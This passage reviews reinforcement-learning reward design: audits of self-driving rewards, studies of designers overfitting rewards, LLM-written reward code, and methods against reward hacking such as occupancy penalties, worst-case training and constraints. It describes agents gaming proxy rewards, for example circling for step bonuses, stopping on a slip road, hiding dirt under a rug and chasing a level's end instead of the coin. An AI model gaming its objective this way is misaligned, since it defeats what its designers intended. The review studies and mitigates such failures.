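|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping |
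| Preference order | A drive that everyone thinks worse gets the higher return | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Trained agents misbehave in a way that raises the return | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about, such as comfort, has no term | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms cover the same harm, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
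| Trial and error | The designer tunes the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

To test preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with leaving the car parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven gave the drive with the crash a higher return. One of the seven gives up to 5 points every tenth of a second, with the maximum at 5 metres per second, and deducts 10 for a collision. Slightly more than two tenths of a second of driving at that speed offsets the collision penalty.

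The other two rewards prefer parking to a certain crash, but they still imply that some risk of crashing is acceptable. To find that level, Knox and colleagues look for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

return(parked) = p × return(arrival) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

Suppose a reward function gives +10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −100 for crashing. If a policy arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes, its expected reward equals that of staying parked when 10p − 100(1 − p) = 0, so p = 10/11. A policy that crashes on one drive in eleven therefore scores the same as staying parked, and one that crashes on one drive in twelve scores higher. The penalty allows one crash for every ten arrivals, though 100 may look severe beside a reward of 10. If the designer wanted at least 100,000 arrivals per crash, the penalty would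 have to be a million.

Knox and colleagues converted these thresholds into kilometres per crash and compared them with American accident rates. As a very low standard, they took the crash rate of drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for those driving over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that, and even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would be acceptable. The calculation relies on guesses about route lengths and speeds, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard. But even a tenfold error would leave the other rewards far too lenient.

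One argument for penalizing crashes lightly is that an agent that has not yet learned to drive will crash often, and if each crash loses it a million points, it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they point out that the right penalty for training then depends on the agent's skill, while the harm done by a crash does not. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

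The shaping terms they found included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes or straying from the centre of the lane. Each usually encourages good driving, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Of the ten papers they studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for the task itself. Only one discussed the drawbacks, reporting that its reward led a racing car to keep to the middle of the track even where that was slower.

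Writing down real outcomes isn't easy either. A reward proportional to distance covered scores a taxi that always drops passengers halfway the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. They suggest expressing every outcome in money so that designers don't have to invent weights. Governments already put a monetary value on preventing a death, which the US Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million in 2020.

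Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found similar problems. Many of the rewards it reviewed used a fixed, hand-set collision penalty, so a low-speed scrape was penalised as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Nine publications left out comfort. Two penalised hard braking, which can conflict with avoiding a collision. At least one of the rewards also appears in the earlier audit, so the two samples are not fully independent. Both reviews cover published research, and companies may use quite different rewards in commercial vehicles.

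### Rewards that suit one algorithm

In Booth and colleagues' survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. Trial and error lets designers see the agent misbehave and change the reward until the misbehavior stops, but they see only how an agent trained with one algorithm behaves, usually after a short training run. The reward may therefore be overfit to that learning context, meaning that some other reward would do worse there but better across the wider range of contexts.

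Booth and colleagues tested for this in a small simulated task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it cannot eat while thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

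A reward function for this task assigns a number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. In that order, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 reward functions with values between −1 and 1, after removing some that obviously fail. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each under several settings, and ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did on the task metric.

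They then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.07 means the rankings agree on about 53.5% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| What changed | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
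| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

The comparison of algorithms used fewer reward functions because neural networks take longer to train. PPO and A2C agree more than the other pairs do. This may be because both adjust the probabilities of actions directly, while the other two algorithms, Q-learning and DDQN, estimate the value of each action.

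Some reward functions score very differently when the discount factor or learning algorithm changes. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] gave a total score over training of about 94,000 at a discount factor of 0.8 but only about 13,000 at 0.99, averaged over 1,000 new runs. Another reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues had picked out that reward because the gap was so large. When they repeated the test with 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C, so the gap was still large, but nearly half of the original difference was due to chance.

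The near-zero correlations probably overstate the problem. Averages of ten runs are noisy, so even two rankings made with identical settings would not agree perfectly. A change in the discount factor can also change which policy is best under a reward, in which case the two rankings partly reflect different tasks. The score is also a sum over the whole of training, so a reward that leads to a good policy early scores higher than one that leads to an equally good policy later. Researchers comparing algorithms often care about speed, but a hospital that trains a policy once and uses it for years cares mainly about the final policy. Still, the study shows that a reward can work well with one algorithm and fail with another, even when it has only four numbers to adjust.

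### Rating each moment

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to do the same task. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. On average, they tried about four reward functions. Shaping was unnecessary because every available algorithm could learn from the task metric, but 97% of participants used it.

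To check the rewards separately from the learning algorithms, the researchers calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and scored it on the task metric. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. The other 53% misspecified the task, so better training would not have helped.

The main cause was that people rated each state by how good it looked. Participant P25, who thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, assigned a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. This ranks individual states sensibly, since a thirsty agent can't eat. But the agent adds up its rewards, and one that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but seldom thirsty. Even if it is thirsty a tenth of the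 time, it averages 0.17 per step without eating.

Now suppose that the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in P25's grid. On a lucky trip, the agent walks there without becoming thirsty, eats for about ten steps and then walks back thirsty:

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 3.7

That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 a step, which is worse than staying put. On about six trips in ten, the agent would get thirsty before reaching the food and earn even less. So the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. If the food is only three steps away, a lucky trip earns about 0.49 a step, and the agent does better by leaving the water. A reward that passes in an easy layout can therefore fail in a harder one.

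At some point in the session, 83% of participants rated states in this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. P23 warned that an agent might collect positive rewards at the water and never look for food, but still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for being hungry and not thirsty. That reward also failed when the food was far away.

The researchers measured overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layout. They retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a person as having overfit if an abandoned reward scored at least 20,000 points higher than the submitted one with any of the three algorithms. By this measure, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfit. P20, for example, tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that scored 1,031.

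This 68% is weaker evidence than the 53%. Training lasted 5,000 runs, so the threshold amounts to only four extra steps without hunger per run, compared with about 28 for P20's better reward. Each person also had several chances to cross it by luck, given several abandoned rewards and three algorithms. The researchers' definition requires the submitted reward to be better in the context the participant tuned it for, but they could not confirm this because they did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings. The figure still shows that many people discarded a reward that would have been more useful to somebody else.

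These findings all come from one toy task with an agreed metric, and the participants had only an hour. With more time, some would probably have found their mistakes. But real tasks have many more terms to balance, and nobody can calculate the best policy to check the answer.

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared how people without AI expertise use goals and rewards to specify objectives. Participants strongly preferred goals, but they were just as good at specifying and interpreting rewards. Letting people state goals instead of rewards therefore might not prevent specification errors.

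### Scoring a reward against an expert's preferences

A designer can also test a reward on recorded behaviour before training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, have an expert compare examples of behaviour, then check whether the reward's returns put them in the same order. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a version of Kendall's correlation that allows for ties:

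TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. Potential-based shaping does not change the score if the runs being compared start from the same distribution of states.

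They illustrate it with a car that gets 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

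The score counts every pair equally, even though in this example the pair that the reward gets wrong decides whether an unsafe car should drive at all. A designer could raise the score close to 1 by adding a hundred easy comparisons, without fixing the reward. The score also depends on which runs the expert sees, and an optimised policy may do things that appear in none of them. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied behaviour, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, they found that scores from 12 runs correlated highly with scores from 1,200, but a more complicated task might need far more.

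In a user study of the alignment score, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. When they saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. They picked it 93% of the time with the alignment score, and 95% with an added plot of the rankings. They also reported less mental effort. However, the researchers had generated the "expert" ranking from the task metric, so the score was based on nearly the same information that determined which choice was correct. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use an accurate score, but not that a real expert's judgements would produce one.

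Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, ran a harder test. They asked 11 other practitioners to set eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips by eye. The participants saw 15 of those pairs, along with the return their current weights gave each clip. Six participants also saw the alignment score, updated after every change.

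Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score (standard error 18 points) and 20% of the time in the group without it (standard error 20 points). A one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, gave a p-value of 0.042. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The group without the score had five people, so its average and standard error are possible only if one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward had succeeded as often, the group's average would have been about 40%.

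The result is encouraging but needs a larger study. The score saved participants little work, since they adjusted the weights about 44 times with it and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore trained a reward model directly on the expert's comparisons, using a smooth version of the score.

### Language models as reward writers

Language models can now write reward functions as code from a description of the task. An influential early system, *Eureka* (2023), used GPT-4 to write many candidates, trained agents on them, and asked the model to improve the code based on the results. Its rewards matched or beat human ones on every task in one set of robot simulations and on 15 of 20 tasks in another. Most of its rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, so the model was not simply recreating them.

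Searching for reward functions with a language model, as Eureka does, is much faster than trial-and-error design by hand but has the same weaknesses. The search favours rewards that do well on the task metric with the algorithm in use, so it cannot correct a faulty metric and could overfit to that algorithm. It also takes a lot of computation. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Eureka for redundant rounds of evaluation. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods which treat a task as a whole tend to produce very complex rewards, and proposes splitting the task into short stages with simpler guidance for each.

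Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied how these rewards go wrong. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to write shaping rewards for grid-world tasks, then used those rewards to train agents with PPO. In one condition the model had a single attempt, and in another it could revise the reward up to three times after short training runs, with warnings about common mistakes. The table gives average success rates over ten repetitions for four of the nine grid tasks.

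| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor (search a corridor for a key) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap (cross a gap in lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms (find a goal in another room) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The DoorKey average of 58.3% combines reward functions that worked almost perfectly with others that failed almost completely. One gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles to collect it, succeeding about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. P25 made the same mistake. In both cases, small rewards that looked harmless at each step added up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

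The other common fault was misreading the simulator, such as using the wrong number for an action. Complete documentation removed this error. When Wang and colleagues gave Haiku full documentation and a list of common mistakes before its first attempt, its success on DoorKey rose to 79.2%. Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 99.5%. On KeyCorridor, Haiku scored 52.1%, Claude Opus 5 84.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 62.7%.

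With these better instructions, revision added much less. Opus 5 reached 99.9% on both tasks after revising, but Haiku got slightly worse on KeyCorridor, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. So most of the original improvement may have come from telling the model what to avoid. Every experiment used PPO, so the study did not test whether these rewards would work with another algorithm.

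Automatic warnings can also do harm. One check reported reward hacking whenever the return was high and the success rate was low. Some simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so the rate was always zero and the warning appeared every time. In response, the model removed parts of the reward that were working. When the researchers switched this check off in a small test on KeyCorridor with three repetitions, success rose from 71% to 100%.

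Results from medicine are less favourable. *medR* (2026) reports that several language models, including GPT-5, wrote consistently poor reward code for treatment decisions. GPT-5's reward for sepsis scored well on survival (0.73) but less well on the efficiency and safety of treatment (0.50). The comparison favours the paper's own method and uses the paper's own measures of quality, and newer models may do better. But hospital records provide no immediate check on a new treatment policy, whereas in a grid world researchers can see within seconds whether the agent reached the goal.

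### Outcomes or guidance

Standard textbooks advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. Almost no one in these studies followed that advice. Booth and colleagues point out that even Sutton and Barto, who wrote the leading textbook on reinforcement learning, add an exploration bonus to one of their own agents' rewards.

Knox and colleagues defend the textbook advice by considering trade-offs. If the reward contains only real outcomes with the right weights, an agent that gives up some of one to gain more of another has made a good decision. But if the reward also includes a term for staying near the centre of the lane, the agent may give up safety or speed for something nobody values in itself. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) adds that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. This is only a tendency,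 since the cleaning robot that closes its eyes also has a simple reward for an outcome, but one that measures the outcome badly.

Without guidance, agents may learn nothing. On DoorKey, the agent without shaping succeeded 2.3% of the time, while the agent with a hand-written shaping reward succeeded every time. But on FourRooms, every shaping method did worse than no shaping. In Hungry Thirsty, the task metric itself was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C.

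The right choice of reward can even depend on a single setting. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) compared two rewards for training simulated cars. Roach, an established shaped reward, gives the car points for matching the speed, position and direction chosen by a rule-based planner. The other gives points for the percentage of the route completed, gives fewer when the car commits minor violations such as speeding, and ends the run after a major one such as a collision. They judged both rewards by a driving score, the percentage of the route completed with deductions for violations.

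When PPO used 256 recorded steps for each update, the shaped reward scored 34 and the simple one 21. With 1,024 steps, the simple reward scored 38 and the shaped one 2. With the larger updates, the agent trained on the shaped reward got stuck in a poor policy of not driving on many routes, which still earned high reward for position and direction. The driving simulation is much more realistic than a grid world, and the result supports Booth and colleagues' finding that the ranking of rewards can change with the training settings. A designer with limited computing power would have rejected the simple reward, even though it was better at scale. With 30 times as much data and even larger updates, a version of the agent trained on the simple reward scored 64.

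The shaped reward also had a loophole. Its planner's desired speed at a red light is zero, so the car earned the full speed reward by waiting. Because the simulator's lights are red for much longer than they are green, some agents learned to sit through the green light and collect the reward for waiting at the next red one. The simple reward prevents this because it is based on route completion, which cannot exceed 100%.

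The simple reward leaves out guidance, but the weights on its remaining terms still make it fail Knox and colleagues' test of preference order. It gives about one point per percent of the route completed and deducts only one point for a collision, so it ranks a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway (49 points) above a parked car (0 points). Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the penalty small so that an untrained agent isn't penalized for starting to drive. That may be sensible for training, but the reward would be a very poor basis for deciding whether a car should be on the road.

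Booth and colleagues propose writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help a particular algorithm learn it. Knox and colleagues accept tuning by trial and error if designers apply it only to a separate shaping reward. A designer could then use small crash penalties or lane-keeping bonuses in training, change them freely for a new algorithm, and judge every resulting policy by the same task definition. This is the most sensible position in the dispute because it lets designers guide learning without confusing that guidance with the goal. The task definition still has to be right, and there is no agreed definition for driving. Designers can at least check that theirs ranks outcomes correctly where nearly everyone agrees, such as rating a parked car above a crashed one.

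## Simulations in which the true objective is known

In a simulation, experimenters can supply the agreed objective that real driving lacks. They write one reward function to serve as the true reward and a second, faulty one to serve as the proxy, train an agent on the proxy alone, and then score its policy on both. They can also train another agent directly on the true reward, to measure how much worse the proxy-trained agent does on that reward.

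### Nine faulty proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, applied this design systematically to tasks more complicated than the usual grid worlds. They used simulations of motorway traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic and a patient with type 1 diabetes, plus the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies for these four tasks, with three kinds of error. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights. A proxy with the wrong concept measures something different from the true reward, such as average speed instead of journey time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures only part of the system, such as the speed of cars near one junction.

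They then trained policies with neural networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

| Simulation | Error in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall in larger networks? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
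| Traffic | Measures speed only near the junction | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | Concept | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

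The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them. Only one of the four weighting errors caused a fall, compared with four of the other five errors. Wrong weights may therefore be less dangerous than wrong measurements, but the two kinds of error overlap. Ignoring political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so a large enough weighting error becomes a conceptual error.

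The merging case shows how a sudden shift happens. The agent controls a car on a slip road, while a standard model of human driving controls the cars around it. The true reward favours short journeys, but the proxy rewards the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the motorway traffic, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and never merge.

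Suppose ten cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and a merging car travelling at 15 slows them to 17. The average speed is then 16.8. If the merging car stops on the slip road instead, the other ten stay at 20 and the average rises to 18.2, even though the stopped car never arrives. A policy between these two, such as creeping forward and merging very slowly, could easily score worse than either on both rewards. This may be why the behaviour changes abruptly, and a designer who tested only small networks would have seen nothing wrong.

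Pan and colleagues tried three other ways of making an agent more capable, each in one simulation. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both rewards, but later the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. This proxy, which penalises jerky movement too little, had not lowered the true reward when only the network size changed, so a "No" in the table does not mean that a proxy is safe. In traffic, they rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In the epidemic, testing more of the population gave the agent a more accurate picture of infections, but the true reward fell slightly, with no clear change in the proxy.

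The last two results are weaker evidence that better optimisation causes reward hacking, because the agents did not become better at earning the proxy reward. They show that many policies can earn similar proxy rewards but very different true rewards, and that changing the agent's controls or sensors can change which of these policies it learns.

Poor correlation between the proxy and true rewards does not explain most of the failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy in four of the tasks and found it negative only in the merging task with average speed as the proxy. In the others it was positive even for the fully trained policies, though lower than early in training.

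They also asked whether a designer could spot a bad policy without seeing its true reward, given one trusted policy for comparison. Their detectors measured how differently the two policies would act in the situations reached by the policy being checked. One of the researchers had labelled each policy acceptable or problematic from its true reward. A detector's score was how often it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. When the proxy in the merging task was average speed, two detectors based on the average difference scored 53% and 55%. One based on the range of differences scored 71%, but only 57% when the proxy was speed near the junction. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, and a designer would not know in advance which one to trust.

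### Whose true reward?

These experiments show what happens when an agent is trained on a reward with a given error. Because the experimenters chose the errors, the results cannot show how often designers make such errors or how large the errors usually are, and five falls out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The experimenters also chose the true reward, and in two of the simulations that choice largely determines whether the agent did badly.

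In the epidemic simulation, the agent can raise, lower or maintain the level of social restrictions each day. The true reward includes a political penalty for restrictions that the public may resent when few people are visibly ill, but the proxy omits it. With this proxy, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because of the penalty, although a health minister might still prefer this policy.

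In the diabetes simulation, the agent sets a patient's insulin dose every five minutes. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and expected cost to the patient as the true reward. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit for dangerously low blood sugar at $1,350. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose, which counts as a failure under this true reward.

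Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but reversed the roles of the two objectives. Their proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin, and their true reward is a standard measure of health risk. An agent that saves money by letting blood sugar leave the healthy range is a much clearer case of reward hacking. The two papers' results for "glucose control" therefore rest on different assumptions about what the patient wants.

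### Staying close to an acceptable policy

Laidlaw and colleagues used these simulations to test their theory that keeping a new policy's occupancy measure close to a base policy's prevents reward hacking. They could not list how often a policy visits each state because the simulations have far too many, so they trained a second neural network, called a discriminator, to guess whether a given state and action came from the new policy or the base policy.

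If the discriminator sees equal numbers of examples from each, its best guess reveals the ratio of the two frequencies. For example, if a situation makes up 2% of the new policy's steps and 1% of the base policy's, then two thirds of the examples of it come from the new policy, and the odds are 2 to 1. The network's output d is the logarithm of these odds, so e^d is the ratio itself. The chi-squared divergence and the reward used for training are then

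χ² ≈ average of (e^d − 1) over the new policy's steps

training reward = proxy reward − (λ / √χ²) × e^d

where λ is the strength of the penalty. In each round, the method collects runs from both policies, updates the discriminator, recalculates the rewards and improves the policy. A situation that has become 50 times as common costs 50 times as much as one whose frequency has not changed. Because these ratios can become enormous, Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty on any one step. Without a cap, numerical errors stopped the training.

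The base policies imitated a model of human drivers, a mixture of hand-written and real government responses to the pandemic, and an established insulin controller. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 |
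| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Best penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Best penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, all three policies were far worse than the base policy. The best occupancy penalty prevented this and narrowed the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward by 84% in traffic, 86% in glucose control and 21% in the pandemic. Penalising changes in action probabilities worked almost as well in traffic but gave no real improvement in the other two. This fits the theory that small changes in action can accumulate.

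The theory also favours the chi-squared divergence over the KL divergence, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Chi-squared gave the best results in traffic and glucose control, but the best pandemic result came from a KL penalty on how often the policy visited each state.

Each "best" entry is the highest score from between seven and fourteen penalty strengths. Laidlaw and colleagues picked it by looking at the true reward, which a practitioner could not do. The choice of strength greatly affects the result. In traffic, with the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, the best strength scored −1.15 thousand. A quarter of that strength scored −54 thousand, almost as bad as no penalty at all. In glucose control, the best strength was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. A quarter of that strength and five times that strength both left the patient worse off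 than the base policy did, scoring −93 thousand and −113 thousand.

In theory, the strength can be set from the correlation between the two rewards. The values that worked best in traffic and glucose control correspond to a correlation of about 0.98. A cautious designer who did not know the correlation could use the theoretical maximum strength of one standard deviation. According to the same published results, this would have given −1.85 thousand in traffic, an improvement on the base policy, and −12.20 in the pandemic, about the same as the base policy. In glucose control it would have given −113 thousand, a poor result for the patient whatever the cause. The results there varied widely between training runs, so the problem may be unstable training rather than the theory.

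### Training against the worst possible reward

The 2026 paper *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains the policy against a worst-case reward function instead of assuming that the proxy is roughly right. The designer specifies a correlation. The method considers every reward function that has this correlation with the proxy under the base policy, and picks the one under which the current policy does worst. It then improves the policy against that reward and repeats both steps. The worst-case reward has an exact formula, so the method does not need to train a second agent as an adversary.

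A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This assumption prevents the opponent from choosing absurd rewards. The designer can also see which features the opponent exploits. In traffic, it mostly exploited the distance between cars.

The correlation is usually unknown. The researchers trained a policy for each of several assumed correlations and chose among them by worst-case score, which does not require the true reward. They compared the results with the occupancy penalty, and also with a version of that penalty whose discriminator had more training. These are the average true rewards:

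| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 |
| Occupancy penalty | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 |
| Occupancy penalty, better discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 |
| Worst-case training | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 |
| Worst-case training, known features | −675 | −9.90 | Not tested |

Worst-case training beat the original occupancy penalty in the pandemic simulation and, by a small margin, in glucose control, but did worse in traffic. The general version of worst-case training had almost no advantage in the pandemic and glucose simulations over the penalty with the better discriminator. This suggests that much of the gain in those two simulations came from estimating the occupancy measures more accurately, although the better discriminator made the results worse in traffic.

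The method's advantage on worst-case scores is much larger. In traffic, under the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation, the occupancy-penalty policy scored 19,600 standard deviations below the base policy, while the worst-case policy scored only 268 below. This advantage is expected, because worst-case training optimises this score. Every general worst-case score in the three simulations was also negative, so none of these policies was guaranteed to beat the base policy, even though most of them did.

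In the traffic simulation, only two of the nine assumed correlations, 0.3 and 0.4, produced a policy better than the base policy. The method used the worst-case score to choose 0.3, without using the true reward. This is the most useful result for a practitioner because it addresses the main weakness of the earlier experiments, though one success does not establish that the approach works in general.

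The two papers' results for the occupancy penalty also disagree. In the pandemic simulation, it improved on the base policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments but did worse in the later ones. The disagreement is larger in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes and can cheat by standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant looks watered. At the same penalty strength, the robot scored about 8.0 in the first paper and 0.5 in the second, with base policies near 6 in both. Implementation details evidently matter a lot, which is worrying for anyone who must use the method without a true reward to check it.

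### Forbidding known exploits

Constrained reinforcement learning limits particular kinds of behaviour, usually by defining a cost that the agent must keep below a threshold. In practice, many methods multiply the cost by a fixed or adjustable weight and subtract it from the reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives an example small enough to follow completely.

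In one simulation, a robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover a patch with a rug. The proxy reward is a sensor's count of the cells without visible dirt, and the true reward is the number of deliveries to the bin. Across 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that always used the rug averaged 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, while one that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6. An agent trained on the proxy in one fixed layout covered two patches and delivered none.

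Osei then subtracted 2 points from the reward for each use of the rug, and another 2 if the robot was still carrying dirt at the end. Each use of the rug still earned 1 point, so it now lost 1 overall. The new agent never used the rug and delivered two patches out of four. It also learned from 20 recorded runs of the honest policy, because random exploration finds the rug far more easily than the whole sequence of vacuuming, travelling and emptying. The agent needed these recordings; when new experience gradually overwrote them in an earlier version's memory, its true reward fell back towards that of the agent trained without the penalties.

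The paper proves that in this environment, over any run,

gain in proxy reward = true reward + cost

The new agent's figures were 3 = 2 + 1, so it still held one patch of dirt when the run ended, although the paper describes the policy as free of abandoned dirt. If a designer caps the cost at K, the true reward is at least the proxy gain minus K.

But in this equation the true reward is the proxy gain minus the cost, so a designer who could write down the cost could have written down the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues remark that constraints replace the problem of designing a reward with the problem of designing constraints. Constraints that forbid only known exploits do not prevent new ones. Constraints are most useful when a few unacceptable actions are easy to specify but the rest of the objective is not.

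### Training levels and test levels

Osei tested the agents only in their training layout, so they may have learned a route rather than how to clean. Researchers long overlooked this kind of overfitting because they usually tested game-playing agents on the same games used for training.

In 2018, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level and the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and even those trained on 16,000 scored lower on new levels than on their training levels. A year later, their Procgen benchmark extended the test to 16 games. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels in almost all of them, and some games required as many as 10,000 training levels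 to close the gap between training and test scores.

Larger networks did better on new levels in these tests, but in Pan and colleagues' simulations they often did worse on the true reward. The results differ because agents in these games were trained on the true reward, while those in the simulations were trained on a proxy for it.

More training levels do not always help, even when the reward is correct. In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere after training, and agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The agents could still jump over obstacles, but they had learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Training on more levels with the coin at the far right would not have distinguished the two goals.

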